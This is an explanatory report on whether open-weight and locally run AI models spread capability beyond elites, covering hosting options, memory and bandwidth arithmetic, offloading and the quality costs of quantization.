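# Do local and open-weight models spread AI capability beyond elites?

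## What open weights and local running are, and what spreading AI would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download and run. The download contains the model's "weights", the numbers its developer produced through long and expensive training. A person can run the model on a laptop, a school can run it on its own server, and a company can run it in a data centre and sell access over the internet. The owner of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to the owner's service.

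Enthusiasts think open weights make AI available to everyone, not just the handful of companies that can afford to build it. Sceptics answer that a free model file is of little use to people who lack a powerful computer or the skill to set the model up, so most of the gain goes to firms and hobbyists. Judging between these views requires knowing what the file contains and what a user has to do with it.

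### From training to a file of numbers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, the model computes a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Which token it produces depends on the model's parameters, which here means the same thing as its weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes a family of six models ranging from 0.9 billion parameters (a 2.2-gigabyte file) to 375 billion (758 gigabytes).

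Developers set a model's parameters in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. The K2 Team's largest model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training. Post-training then makes the model useful by training it on examples of good answers or rewarding it for solving problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

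Inference means using the finished model. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. Someone who downloads open weights pays for inference but not for training, so a university department or a small company can work with a model it could not have afforded to train.

Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it with Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral with 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Each layer of the network has eight "expert" blocks, and a small router picks two of them for each token. The computing work per token therefore matches that of a 13-billion-parameter model, but the machine still has to hold all 47 billion parameters in memory because the next token may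 need different experts.

Two models that the K2 Team trained on the same data illustrate the tradeoff. One is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token. The other has about 36 billion parameters but activates fewer than 5 billion per token, about a seventh as many. Their files are nearly the same size, at 70 and 75 gigabytes, and the second model matches the first or comes within a few points of it on every benchmark in the comparison.

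### Open-weight and open-source

People often call all of these models "open source". In ordinary software, the term means that anyone can get the source code, change it and rebuild the program. Weights are more like a program that someone else has already built. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data, which most developers don't release. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) adds that without the data and training methods, outside researchers can't verify a developer's claims about a model's safety.

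The line between the two is disputed. The usual reference point is the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that the definition does not require the full training data, only "sufficiently detailed information" about it. The K2 Team went well beyond this by publishing 21.6 terabytes of training data, along with the logs, the code and 380 intermediate versions of its models. Meta's Llama models fall well short of the definition, with weights under a restrictive licence and no training code.

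In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, and found two camps. "Purists" wanted to keep the strict meaning of open source, and some of them insisted on data and code. "Pragmatists" cared about what a release let them do, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless", since hardly anyone could afford to retrain it. On the narrow question of who can use AI, the pragmatists seem right. A shopkeeper gains nothing directly from 21.6 terabytes of training text. Full openness first helps researchers and rival developers, and it helps other people only through what those researchers and developers find or build.

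People began running such models at home in early 2023, when Meta limited the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others it approved case by case. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts that someone leaked them to the public within about a week. The Reddit forum took its name from the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. In July 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters (Chen, *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*). Its successor, Kimi K3, followed a year later with 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, and Moonshot called it the first open-source model in the 3-trillion-parameter class (Yicai, *Moonshot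 AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Moonshot published the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. By then open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the average lag at four months in May 2026), but the largest were far too big to run on an ordinary home computer.

### Three ways to use the same weights

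Running a model locally means running it on a machine that the user owns or controls. The user pays for hardware up front and afterwards only for electricity, which makes the economics easy to misjudge. One forum member in the study by Lee and colleagues calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, not counting the price of the machine, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to recoup its price compared with paying for OpenAI's models.

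Local running also takes the most skill. The user has to pick a version of the model that fits the machine, install a program such as llama.cpp to run it, and fix whatever breaks. Forum members complained of a steep learning curve and scattered instructions, and one asked why it was any harder than running the Firefox browser. Those discussions end in January 2025, so they may overstate the difficulty today. In return, the user has to trust very few people. The model file and the software have to be sound, but no company sees the text. One member worked with language models in therapy and ran them locally to protect patients' privacy.

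The hardware needed to run an open-weight model depends largely on the model's size. The K2 Team built its smallest model for phones and its 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models for consumer computers. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on Dell's customer portal lists only one compatible Dell machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips. All of these models are open-weight and free to download.

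Someone whose own machine is too small can rent a bigger one from a cloud company and load the weights there. Instead of buying hardware upfront, they typically pay for as long as the server is on, even when nobody is using the model. Renting suits a firm with steady traffic, or a researcher who needs a large machine for an afternoon. It takes much the same skill as running a model at home, plus some knowledge of running a remote server. The renter has to trust the cloud company, which holds the hardware and can close the account, but the renter chooses the model and can take the same weights to a competitor.

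Most people would find it far easier to let a hosting company do all of this. The company runs the model on its own servers, and the customer uses it through an app or through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to the model. Using an app takes no skill beyond typing, while using an API takes a little programming. Customers don't have to buy hardware, and they usually pay per token or by subscription, though some services are free.

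Customers of a hosted model have to trust the company that runs it. The company sees everything they send, and it can raise the price, replace the model or switch it off. One forum member found that unannounced changes to an API had broken an established workflow. This can happen just as easily with a hosted open-weight model as with a closed one, but customers of the open-weight model can leave the host and keep using the same model.

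Kimi K3.1 Pro went from closed to open-weight within weeks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in October 2026 for use in the company's own apps and API, and promised the weights by November 4. Until the weights appeared, K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on November 5, and from then on any company with suitable servers could offer the model. Customers of Moonshot's app may not have noticed a change, but they were no longer limited to Moonshot as a provider.

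### Who the elites are, and three tests of spread

In this report, elites include the leading AI companies and the large technology firms. They also include well-funded organisations in rich countries, since a big bank or a research university can buy servers and hire people to run them, and individuals with unusual money or technical skill. A hobbyist with two expensive graphics cards and time to fix software has no power in the usual sense, but most people in the world have neither the cards nor the know-how. If open weights reached only such hobbyists, AI would have spread from a very small elite to a somewhat larger one, but not to a village school, a nurse without a technical background or the owner of a corner shop.

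Asking whether AI has spread beyond elites means asking about reach (how many people gain, and which people), level (how strong a capability they get) and control (whether somebody else can take it away).

A free chatbot from a large company has enormous reach, because using it takes only a phone and a connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted almost a billion users of general-purpose AI by early 2026. The chatbot's level of capability may be quite high too, but its users have no control. The company can add advertising, block a country, cap the number of questions or shut the service down, and users have no copy on their own devices to fall back on. Kimi K3's weights give a high level of capability and firm control to the few who own the right server, but they have hardly any direct reach. Many people could run a small model on a phone, and nobody could take it from them,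 but it can do much less.

People who download a model's weights have unusually strong control over them because a release is irreversible. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish most models, can delete a file but not the copies people have already made. This also means that the developer can't push a fix to every copy or take the weights back from someone who misuses them. The safety report stresses that users with bad intentions can remove a model's safeguards much more easily when they hold the weights.

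### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies that release models often say they are "democratising" AI. Seger and colleagues identified four things these companies might mean by this.

Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or, in some regions, better internet access. Democratising development means helping more people to design and adapt AI. One example is BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 volunteers built and that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means sharing the money AI makes more widely. Kevin Scott, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a few companies on the American West Coast. One proposal, the "Windfall Clause", would bind a firm to give away part of its profits once they passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic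 output. Democratising governance means giving the people AI affects a say in decisions about it, for instance through legislation, public hearings or citizens' assemblies.

Different ways of democratising AI can conflict. If the public, properly consulted, wanted to restrict some kind of AI, democratic governance would mean limiting who could use or develop it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug discovery tool. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit from using it, while a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. Keeping the tool in a controlled setting and making the resulting medicines available to everyone would share the benefit without giving everyone the tool. They advise anyone who only means "make available to everyone" to say "broad accessibility", and to keep the language of democracy for cases where people actually get to decide.

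According to *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), Seger and colleagues drew their four notions from news articles and talks, so their list reflects how people in the field use the word "democratisation" more than what it ought to mean. The list also doesn't account for how capable a model is. A weak model on every phone would count as democratised use, even if a few companies kept much stronger models for themselves.

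Releasing a model's weights spreads AI only in part. Anyone who can run the model or pay a host can use it, and people who couldn't build a model can adapt one. Some profit spreads as well. Lee and colleagues found forum members who sold customised models and on-site installations to businesses. The disagreement is over governance. The developer alone decides whether to publish, except when weights are leaked, as LLaMA's were. Some forum members thought that publishing weights would make it harder for governments to legislate against AI, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once copies are everywhere, and they had little fear of misuse. This is the best argument for open weights for people who worry mainly about companies and states dictating what individuals may do with AI, but it is a reason for caution if the public as a whole should be able to set limits, because the public loses control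 over the technology when each user controls a private copy.

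## How much memory and speed a model needs

Whether a user can run a private copy of a model depends mostly on how much memory their machine has and how fast it can move data from that memory to its processor. Users can work out both limits with simple arithmetic before downloading anything.

### Fitting the weights

Computers store numbers as bits, and eight bits make a byte. The size of a model file is therefore roughly:

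file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits, a common format for published weights, each parameter takes two bytes. The K2 Team's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, should take 750 gigabytes (GB), and its file takes 758. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, which shrinks the file in proportion but lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes 4 GB instead of 16.

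Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, mostly because they keep some of the numbers at higher precision. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, lists 4-bit versions of a 35-billion-parameter model at 20.5 to 24.7 GB in its guide *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, while the formula gives 17.5 GB.

For a model to run at a reasonable speed, its whole file should fit in memory. This can be the computer's ordinary memory (RAM), the smaller and much faster memory on a graphics card, or the two together.

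### The memory a conversation takes

The weights are not the only thing in memory. To produce the next token, a language model draws on every earlier token in the conversation. Reprocessing all of them each time would waste a great deal of work, so the software saves two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for each token in each layer of the network. The key helps the model work out how relevant that token is to the current one, and the value holds the information it passes on. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. In the standard design its size is:

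cache size = tokens × layers × 2 × numbers per key × bytes per number

BLOOM, the model that volunteers built, has 176 billion parameters in 70 layers, with 14,336 numbers per key. At two bytes per number, each token adds about 4 MB to the cache. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised AI chips, calculates that eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips with 80 GB each could hold BLOOM and the cache for about 66,000 tokens of text. The weights would take 352 GB and the cache about 265 GB.

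Newer models store far fewer numbers per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a 4-billion-parameter model with 36 layers and 1,024 numbers per key, each token adds about 147 kilobytes, so a 4,000-token chat needs 0.6 GB. A 32,000-token document needs 4.7 GB, more than twice the size of the model's weights at 4 bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that at long context the cache can match or exceed the weights.

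Developers now advertise context windows (the most text a model can handle at once) of a million tokens. With the standard design, a context that long would take up 147 GB of memory even in this small model, so developers have changed the design. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model in which three of every four layers use "linear attention", which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of an entry for every token. The model handles a million tokens with about a quarter of the usual memory and computation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 similarly uses the company's own variant of linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers.

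Users should still allow for more memory than the weights take up. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash* guide, for example, adds 20 to 32 GB for the cache, the software and the operating system when running the 428-billion-parameter model with a context of only 16,000 tokens.

### How fast a model can write

When a model writes, the processor has to read every active weight from memory for each new token. It does very little with each one, just a multiplication and an addition, and then needs the next. The processor can calculate far faster than the memory can supply it, so it spends most of its time waiting. This puts a ceiling on speed:

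tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The bytes read per token are the active weights plus whatever the model reads from the cache. Memory bandwidth is how many gigabytes per second the machine can move from memory to the processor.

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives figures for an ordinary desktop processor, which performs about a trillion operations per second but loads only about 50 GB of data per second. To stay busy, it would need to perform 20 operations on every byte it loads. A 4-bit model requires only two operations per half-byte weight, or four per byte, so the processor spends about four-fifths of its time waiting for data.

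Memory bandwidth also limits speed on expensive chips. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a bandwidth of 2,039 GB per second. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes 14 GB, so the chip can write at most about 145 tokens per second for one user, though its arithmetic units are fast enough for roughly 10,000.

Actual speeds fall short of the ceiling, sometimes by a lot. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters generating text for a single user. Nvidia's modest L4 card achieved about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 achieved only 27%. The paper attributes the H100's shortfall to delays in the computer's main processor, which has to launch each step of the calculation on the chip. An expensive chip may therefore speed up a small model for one person much less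 than its specifications suggest.

Mixture-of-experts models can run faster than dense models of the same size because the processor reads only the active parameters for each token. The Qwen4 model has 35 billion parameters but activates 3 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the processor reads about 1.5 GB per token, so a desktop with 50 GB per second of memory bandwidth can generate at most about 33 tokens per second, compared with about 3 for a dense model of the same size. People can therefore use a fairly large model on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, provided the computer has enough memory.

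That condition is hard to meet because the inactive experts take up memory too. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash activates only 23 billion of its 428 billion parameters, but Unsloth tells users to plan on keeping all the weights in memory, which takes a machine with 256 GB for the 4-bit version. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) argues that someone who wants to run a frontier model for their own use has to buy several data-centre chips just for their memory, and so pays for a great deal of computing power that goes unused. It finds that consumer machines with a lot of memory have a more suitable balance of memory and computing power, but still not enough memory for a frontier model.

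### Reading a long prompt

Before a model can answer, it has to process the prompt, and the speed of this step usually depends on how fast the processor can do arithmetic. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the processor can load a weight once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of them. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation when writing an answer as when reading a prompt.

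Processing a prompt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a 4-billion-parameter model needs about 80 trillion operations to process a 10,000-token document. An A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, could do this in about a quarter of a second. The desktop processor, which can perform one trillion per second, would take at least 80 seconds before the first word of the answer appeared. People who mostly chat may hardly notice this delay, but it is an obstacle for anyone who wants to use a cheap computer to go through contracts or medical records.

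The rule has exceptions. *SPAD* shows that memory bandwidth matters more for very short prompts, because the processor uses each weight for only a few tokens, and for very long ones. *FengHuang* adds that memory is more likely to limit prompt reading in sparser models, which activate a smaller share of their parameters.

During generation, a host that serves many people at once can likewise load a weight once and use it for one token of each person's answer. It still has to read each person's cache separately, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out, but it can generate far more tokens per chip than a lone user can.

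### From a laptop to twelve desktops

The table applies the formulas to three models at 4 bits, assuming that the machines reach their full bandwidth and leaving out the cache.

| Model | Weights | Read per token | Machine | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 2 GB | 2 GB | Basic laptop, 50 GB/s | 25 |
| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 15 GB | 32 GB graphics card, about 1,800 GB/s | 120 |
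| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | 1,400 GB | 52 GB | Twelve 128 GB desktops, about 256 GB/s each | 5 |

The small model is easy to run. Even a laptop with 8 GB of memory can hold it alongside the operating system and a conversation of a few thousand tokens, and 25 tokens per second is faster than most people read.

The 30-billion-parameter model suits a top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. Its actual file would probably be closer to 20 GB than 15 GB, which still leaves enough memory for a long conversation. A model twice the size would fill the card's memory by itself.

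Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, and the 4-bit figures understate the memory it needs because Moonshot doesn't store all of the model's numbers at 4 bits. According to Unsloth's guide to Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, the experts use a 4-bit format and everything else uses 16 bits. The whole file is 1,560 GB. Twelve desktops could just hold it, with about 7 GB left on each for other uses, so thirteen or fourteen would be more comfortable.

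K3.1 Pro probably has much the same format as K3, since Moonshot AI describes it as K3 with more post-training. The only reason for doubt is the "8-bit precision" tag on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. If every parameter took 8 bits, the file would be 2.8 terabytes and would need at least 21 desktops.

The mixed format has a larger effect on speed. The dimensions Moonshot AI gives for K3's experts imply that each has about 33 million parameters. The model uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers, or about 49 billion expert parameters per token, which take up some 26 GB. The other 55 billion active parameters are stored at 16 bits and take up about 110 GB. The processor therefore has to read about 137 GB per token, not 52 GB.

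Linking desktops together adds memory but doesn't help much with speed. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds some of the layers and every token passes through the machines in turn, so only one machine is working at any moment. Twelve machines therefore run at roughly the speed of one. Reading 137 GB per token at 256 GB per second limits them to about 2 tokens per second. Compressing the 16-bit part would bring that closer to the 5 in the table. Splitting each layer across all the machines could be faster still, but they would have to exchange results over a network many times for every token.

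Data-centre hardware is faster. Unsloth reports about 20 tokens per second for one user on Nvidia's B200 chips. Unsloth also offers a version of K3 compressed to 594 GB, which would fit on five desktops, though the compression noticeably changes the model's output.

### Running a model that doesn't fit

Someone without enough fast memory can still run a model by offloading, which means keeping part of it in slower memory or on disk. The time per token is then the sum of the times spent reading from each place, and the slower part takes up most of it. Suppose a graphics card has room for only 10 of the 30-billion-parameter model's 15 GB. The card reads its share in about 6 milliseconds, but reading the other 5 GB from ordinary memory at 50 GB per second takes 100 milliseconds. The maximum speed drops from 120 tokens per second to about 9, even though two-thirds of the model is on the card.

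Mixture-of-experts models lose less speed, because the parts that every token uses can stay in fast memory while the experts sit in slower memory. In *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, the Hugging Face user SlavikF tried this with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active. On a workstation with a 32 GB graphics card and 384 GB of ordinary memory, a 3-bit version generated 4.2 tokens per second. It read the prompt at only 15 tokens per second, so a 20,000-token document would take over 20 minutes. The blog Codersera reports similar output speeds, 3 to 9 tokens per second, for a 2-bit version on consumer hardware.

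The Colibrì project took offloading much further in July 2026. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that it ran a 1.5 TB model with only 25 GB of RAM. The model was again GLM-5.2, which takes up 1.5 TB at 16 bits, but Colibrì runs a 4-bit copy of about 370 GB, still more than ten times the computer's memory. A ready-made download of that copy (jlnsrk, *GLM-5.2*) requires about 400 GB of free space on a fast solid-state disk.

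Colibrì's developer describes the method in a post on the forum Hacker News, *Show HN*. GLM-5.2 uses the same 17 billion or so parameters for every token, and these stay in memory, where they take up 9.9 GB. The experts, at about 19 MB each, stay on disk until the model needs them. The model uses 8 experts in each of 75 layers, so it can need to read about 11 GB from disk for every token. According to the Taiwanese site KOCPC, the developer's disk read about 1 GB per second, so the model generated 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second from a cold start.

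At 0.1 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes 50 minutes. The 3,225 tokens that SlavikF's workstation generated in about 13 minutes would take 9 hours. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* describes how Colibrì speeds up as it runs by keeping recently used experts in memory. Some users with faster disks and more memory have reported over 1 token per second. That might be fast enough for a job left running overnight, but hardly for a conversation. The developer wrote that the aim was to make the model work at all, "even slowly".

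gavamedia's *deltafin* takes the same approach with Kimi K3, running it on a single Mac by fetching experts over the internet as needed and saving them to disk. By the arithmetic above, each token can require about 26 GB of experts, more than twice as much as with GLM-5.2. Unless the software compresses it, the rest of the model takes another 110 GB of memory, which is more than most Macs have.

Offloading works much better when developers plan for it. Alibaba's Qwen4 keeps some of what it learned in a lookup table, and the software needs only a few rows at a time, so the table can sit on a solid-state disk without the software reading gigabytes for every token. The table makes up about 22 GB of the 8-bit version's 62 GB download. Unsloth says a 3-bit version needs about 18 GB of memory with the table on disk, so a well-equipped laptop could run a 35-billion-parameter model.

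## How quantization shrinks a model, and what it costs in quality

A 3-bit copy of a 35-billion-parameter model running on a laptop is an approximation of the model its developer trained. Quantization rounds almost every number in the file, and the user can't recover the lost precision without downloading the original. How much this matters depends on the rounding method and the task.

### Rounding four weights by hand

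A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, and a 4-bit number only 16. The software therefore stores each weight as a small whole number, along with a scale factor that turns the whole numbers back into approximate weights. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, give the standard formulas for N bits:

scale = largest weight (ignoring its sign) ÷ (2^(N−1) − 1)

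stored number = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

restored weight = stored number × scale

At 4 bits, the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. If the weights are 0.42, −0.13, 0.05 and −0.28, the largest is 0.42, so the scale is 0.42 ÷ 7 = 0.06.

| Weight | Weight ÷ 0.06 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| −0.13 | −2.17 | −2 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
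| 0.05 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| −0.28 | −4.67 | −5 | −0.30 | 0.02 |

The four weights took 64 bits and now take 16, plus the space for the scale. No weight can be off by more than half a step, which is 0.03 here. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, and Kurt (2026) calculates in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that this cuts the average squared error to about a quarter. Error grows quickly as bits are removed. At 2 bits the only whole numbers are −1, 0 and 1, so the same four weights are restored as 0.42, 0, 0 and −0.42.

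### How one large weight spoils its neighbours

Now suppose the first weight is 2.10 instead of 0.42. The scale must increase to 0.30 to cover it, which rounds two of the other three weights, −0.13 and 0.05, to zero. If a whole layer with millions of weights shared one scale, a few outliers like this could round most of them to zero.

Quantization software limits the damage from outlier weights by splitting a model's weights into small groups, often of 32 or 128, and giving each group its own scale. An outlier then reduces accuracy only within its own group. Smaller groups are more accurate but need more scales. A 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight in a group of 32 and an eighth of a bit in a group of 128.

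Large inputs also amplify rounding errors, because a layer multiplies each weight, including its error, by an input. A small error on a weight with large inputs can therefore do more harm than a big error on another weight. According to *AWQ* (2023), protecting only 1% of the weights greatly reduces the total error. These weights should be chosen by the size of their inputs rather than their own size, according to teaching slides from MIT (2023).

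### Quantizing a finished model

The most common methods work on a model after training, so anyone who has the 16-bit weights can apply them.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler, 2022) rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the error. Suppose weights are rounded to multiples of 0.06, and the weights 0.08 and 0.14 multiply inputs that always rise and fall together. Plain rounding gives 0.06 and 0.12, so their sum is 0.04 too low. GPTQ rounds 0.08 to 0.06, adds the missing 0.02 to the other weight, and rounds the resulting 0.16 to 0.18. The sum is then only 0.02 too high.

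GPTQ runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model to learn which inputs vary together. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) used 1,024 passages of about a thousand tokens each. Frantar and colleagues quantized a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours of graphics-card time, which is within reach of a university department or a determined hobbyist renting a server.

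AWQ also needs calibration data, but uses it to find the weights with the largest inputs. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, so the product stays the same apart from rounding error. With a factor of 2, a weight of 0.08 becomes 0.16 and rounds to 0.18, which is equivalent to 0.09 because the input is halved, so the error falls from 0.02 to 0.01. A third method, SpQR, stores the outliers separately at higher precision.

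*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in over 800 evaluations, measuring how much of a model's above-chance score remained after quantization. The choice of method mattered much more at 3 bits than at 4. At 4 bits, Llama-3-8B kept 90% to 98% of that score with every method used. At 3 bits, it kept 39% with plain rounding, 68% with GPTQ, 73% with AWQ and 89% with SpQR.

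The program llama.cpp has its own formats, with names like Q4_K_M. The 4 is the nominal number of bits per weight. The K marks a family of formats that arranges weights in blocks of 256, splits each block into smaller groups and often rounds the groups' scales too. The M means medium, between the small and large variants. The real number of bits is higher than the nominal one. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) puts Q4_K_M at 4.85 bits per weight and Q2_K at 3.15.

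Converting a model to one of these formats takes a single command and no graphics card, and calibration data is optional. Most users never run the command because someone else has already uploaded the converted model. For example, *QUASAR* (2026) lists 4-bit versions of Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B model from the software company Red Hat and from Hugging Face accounts such as bartowski.

Quantization can save more memory by using extra bits only for the parts of a model that need more precision. *GAMMA* (2026) used an algorithm to learn which parts those were. Its version of Qwen3-14B averaged 2.5 bits and scored 83.1% on a set of standard tests, while a version with 3 bits everywhere scored 81.2%.

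### Rounding during training

In quantization-aware training, the model computes its answers with rounded weights while it is still learning. The training algorithm corrects the resulting mistakes using high-precision calculations, and the model gradually learns weights that still work well after rounding. According to *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026), this ideally uses the same training data as the original model. Few outsiders have that data or the hardware, so developers do most of this training. Google publishes 4-bit models made this way, but not its recipe.

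Outsiders can work around the missing data with distillation, which means training the quantized copy to imitate the full-precision model's output. An account called YoozLabs did this with Qwen3.5-4B. Distillation still requires training a model, so it is much more realistic for small models than for very large ones.

Some developers publish low-precision weights, as Moonshot AI did with the experts in Kimi K3. Users then get the quality that the developer tested, but they can't shrink the model much by quantizing it to 4 bits, because the experts are already at 4 bits.

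The most radical approach is to train models to use only 1 or 2 bits per weight. A user with 8 GB for weights can fill it with fewer precise parameters or many crude ones. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) estimates that the best choice is 2 bits with evenly spaced values, or 1 bit with values that an algorithm fits to the weights. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that the best precision for a fixed amount of memory falls as the training budget grows. These results apply only when developers round the weights during training, and quantizing an existing model to 1 bit usually works badly.

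### Is 4 bits nearly free?

Frantar and colleagues reported in 2022 that quantizing models to 3 or 4 bits caused negligible losses, and later studies have mostly agreed about 4 bits. The 4-bit finding seems to hold for medium-sized models answering one question at a time. Kurt tested 13 llama.cpp formats of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The original averaged 69.5 across five tests, while Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, averaged 69.2 at under a third of the size. It also generated 5.1 tokens per second instead of 2.8 on a server without a graphics card. The most compressed 3-bit format averaged 65.5, and its score on grade-school maths was 68.3%, down from the original's 77.6%.

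In August 2026, Migdał spent about $3,000 on similar tests of a newer model (*Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*). The 4-bit version takes 17 GB instead of the original's 55 GB, and it matched the original on graduate-level science questions, on following instructions and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks for coding agents. The 2-bit version, at 10.7 GB, did noticeably worse on the coding tasks. The two 1-bit versions did about as well as random guessing on the science questions, and more reasoning made them worse because they more often ran out of tokens before answering. Judging by file size, even the smallest "1-bit" version stores about 1.8 bits per weight, and the "2-bit" version about 3.

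Size changes the picture. Zhou and colleagues quantized five Qwen3 models with GPTQ and measured the share of the above-chance score that each one kept:

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 101% | 71% | 31% | 6% |
| 1.7 billion | 101% | 81% | 44% | 4% |
| 4 billion | 100% | 95% | 72% | 3% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 96% | 81% | 2% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 98% | 88% | 8% |

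They attribute part of the difference to larger models amplifying errors less as each layer passes them to the next. Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, found the same pattern in Meta's models. On grade-school maths, 4-bit quantization cut the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2's score from 33% to 18% with AWQ and to 8% with GPTQ. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 fell only from 91% to 88% with AWQ.

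So 4-bit quantization considerably reduces the quality of the models that people with the cheapest devices use. Those people seldom need it, because a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes 1.7 GB and performs about as well as the original.

An average score can also hide one bad result from a user choosing which version of a model to download. Lee, Park and colleagues found that a 4-bit AWQ version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 matched the original's average on one set of six tests, yet fell from 76% to 48% on a test of following instructions. A GPTQ version with the same number of bits scored 73%, so the drop probably came from that particular AWQ conversion.

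### Long reasoning

Many newer models write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which gives small errors more chance to build up. But *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that 4-bit weights lowered such models' accuracy by only about 1% or less.

Quantizing a reasoning model to 3 bits can make it reason for longer and still get more answers wrong. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 competition maths problems. With AWQ at 3 bits, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average reasoning length grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 failures, the model had reached the right answer but kept reasoning and didn't settle on it. Rounding disturbed the model most where it was already uncertain, and at those points it wrote words like "wait"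 and "alternatively" more often. Making such words less likely cut these errors by up to 58%.

A home user would then wait over four times as long for a wrong answer. Bigger models lost fewer points, with a 14-billion-parameter model losing 4 on average at 3 bits. But *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that at 2 bits, even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 falls into repetitive loops on hard problems.

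### Agents and coding

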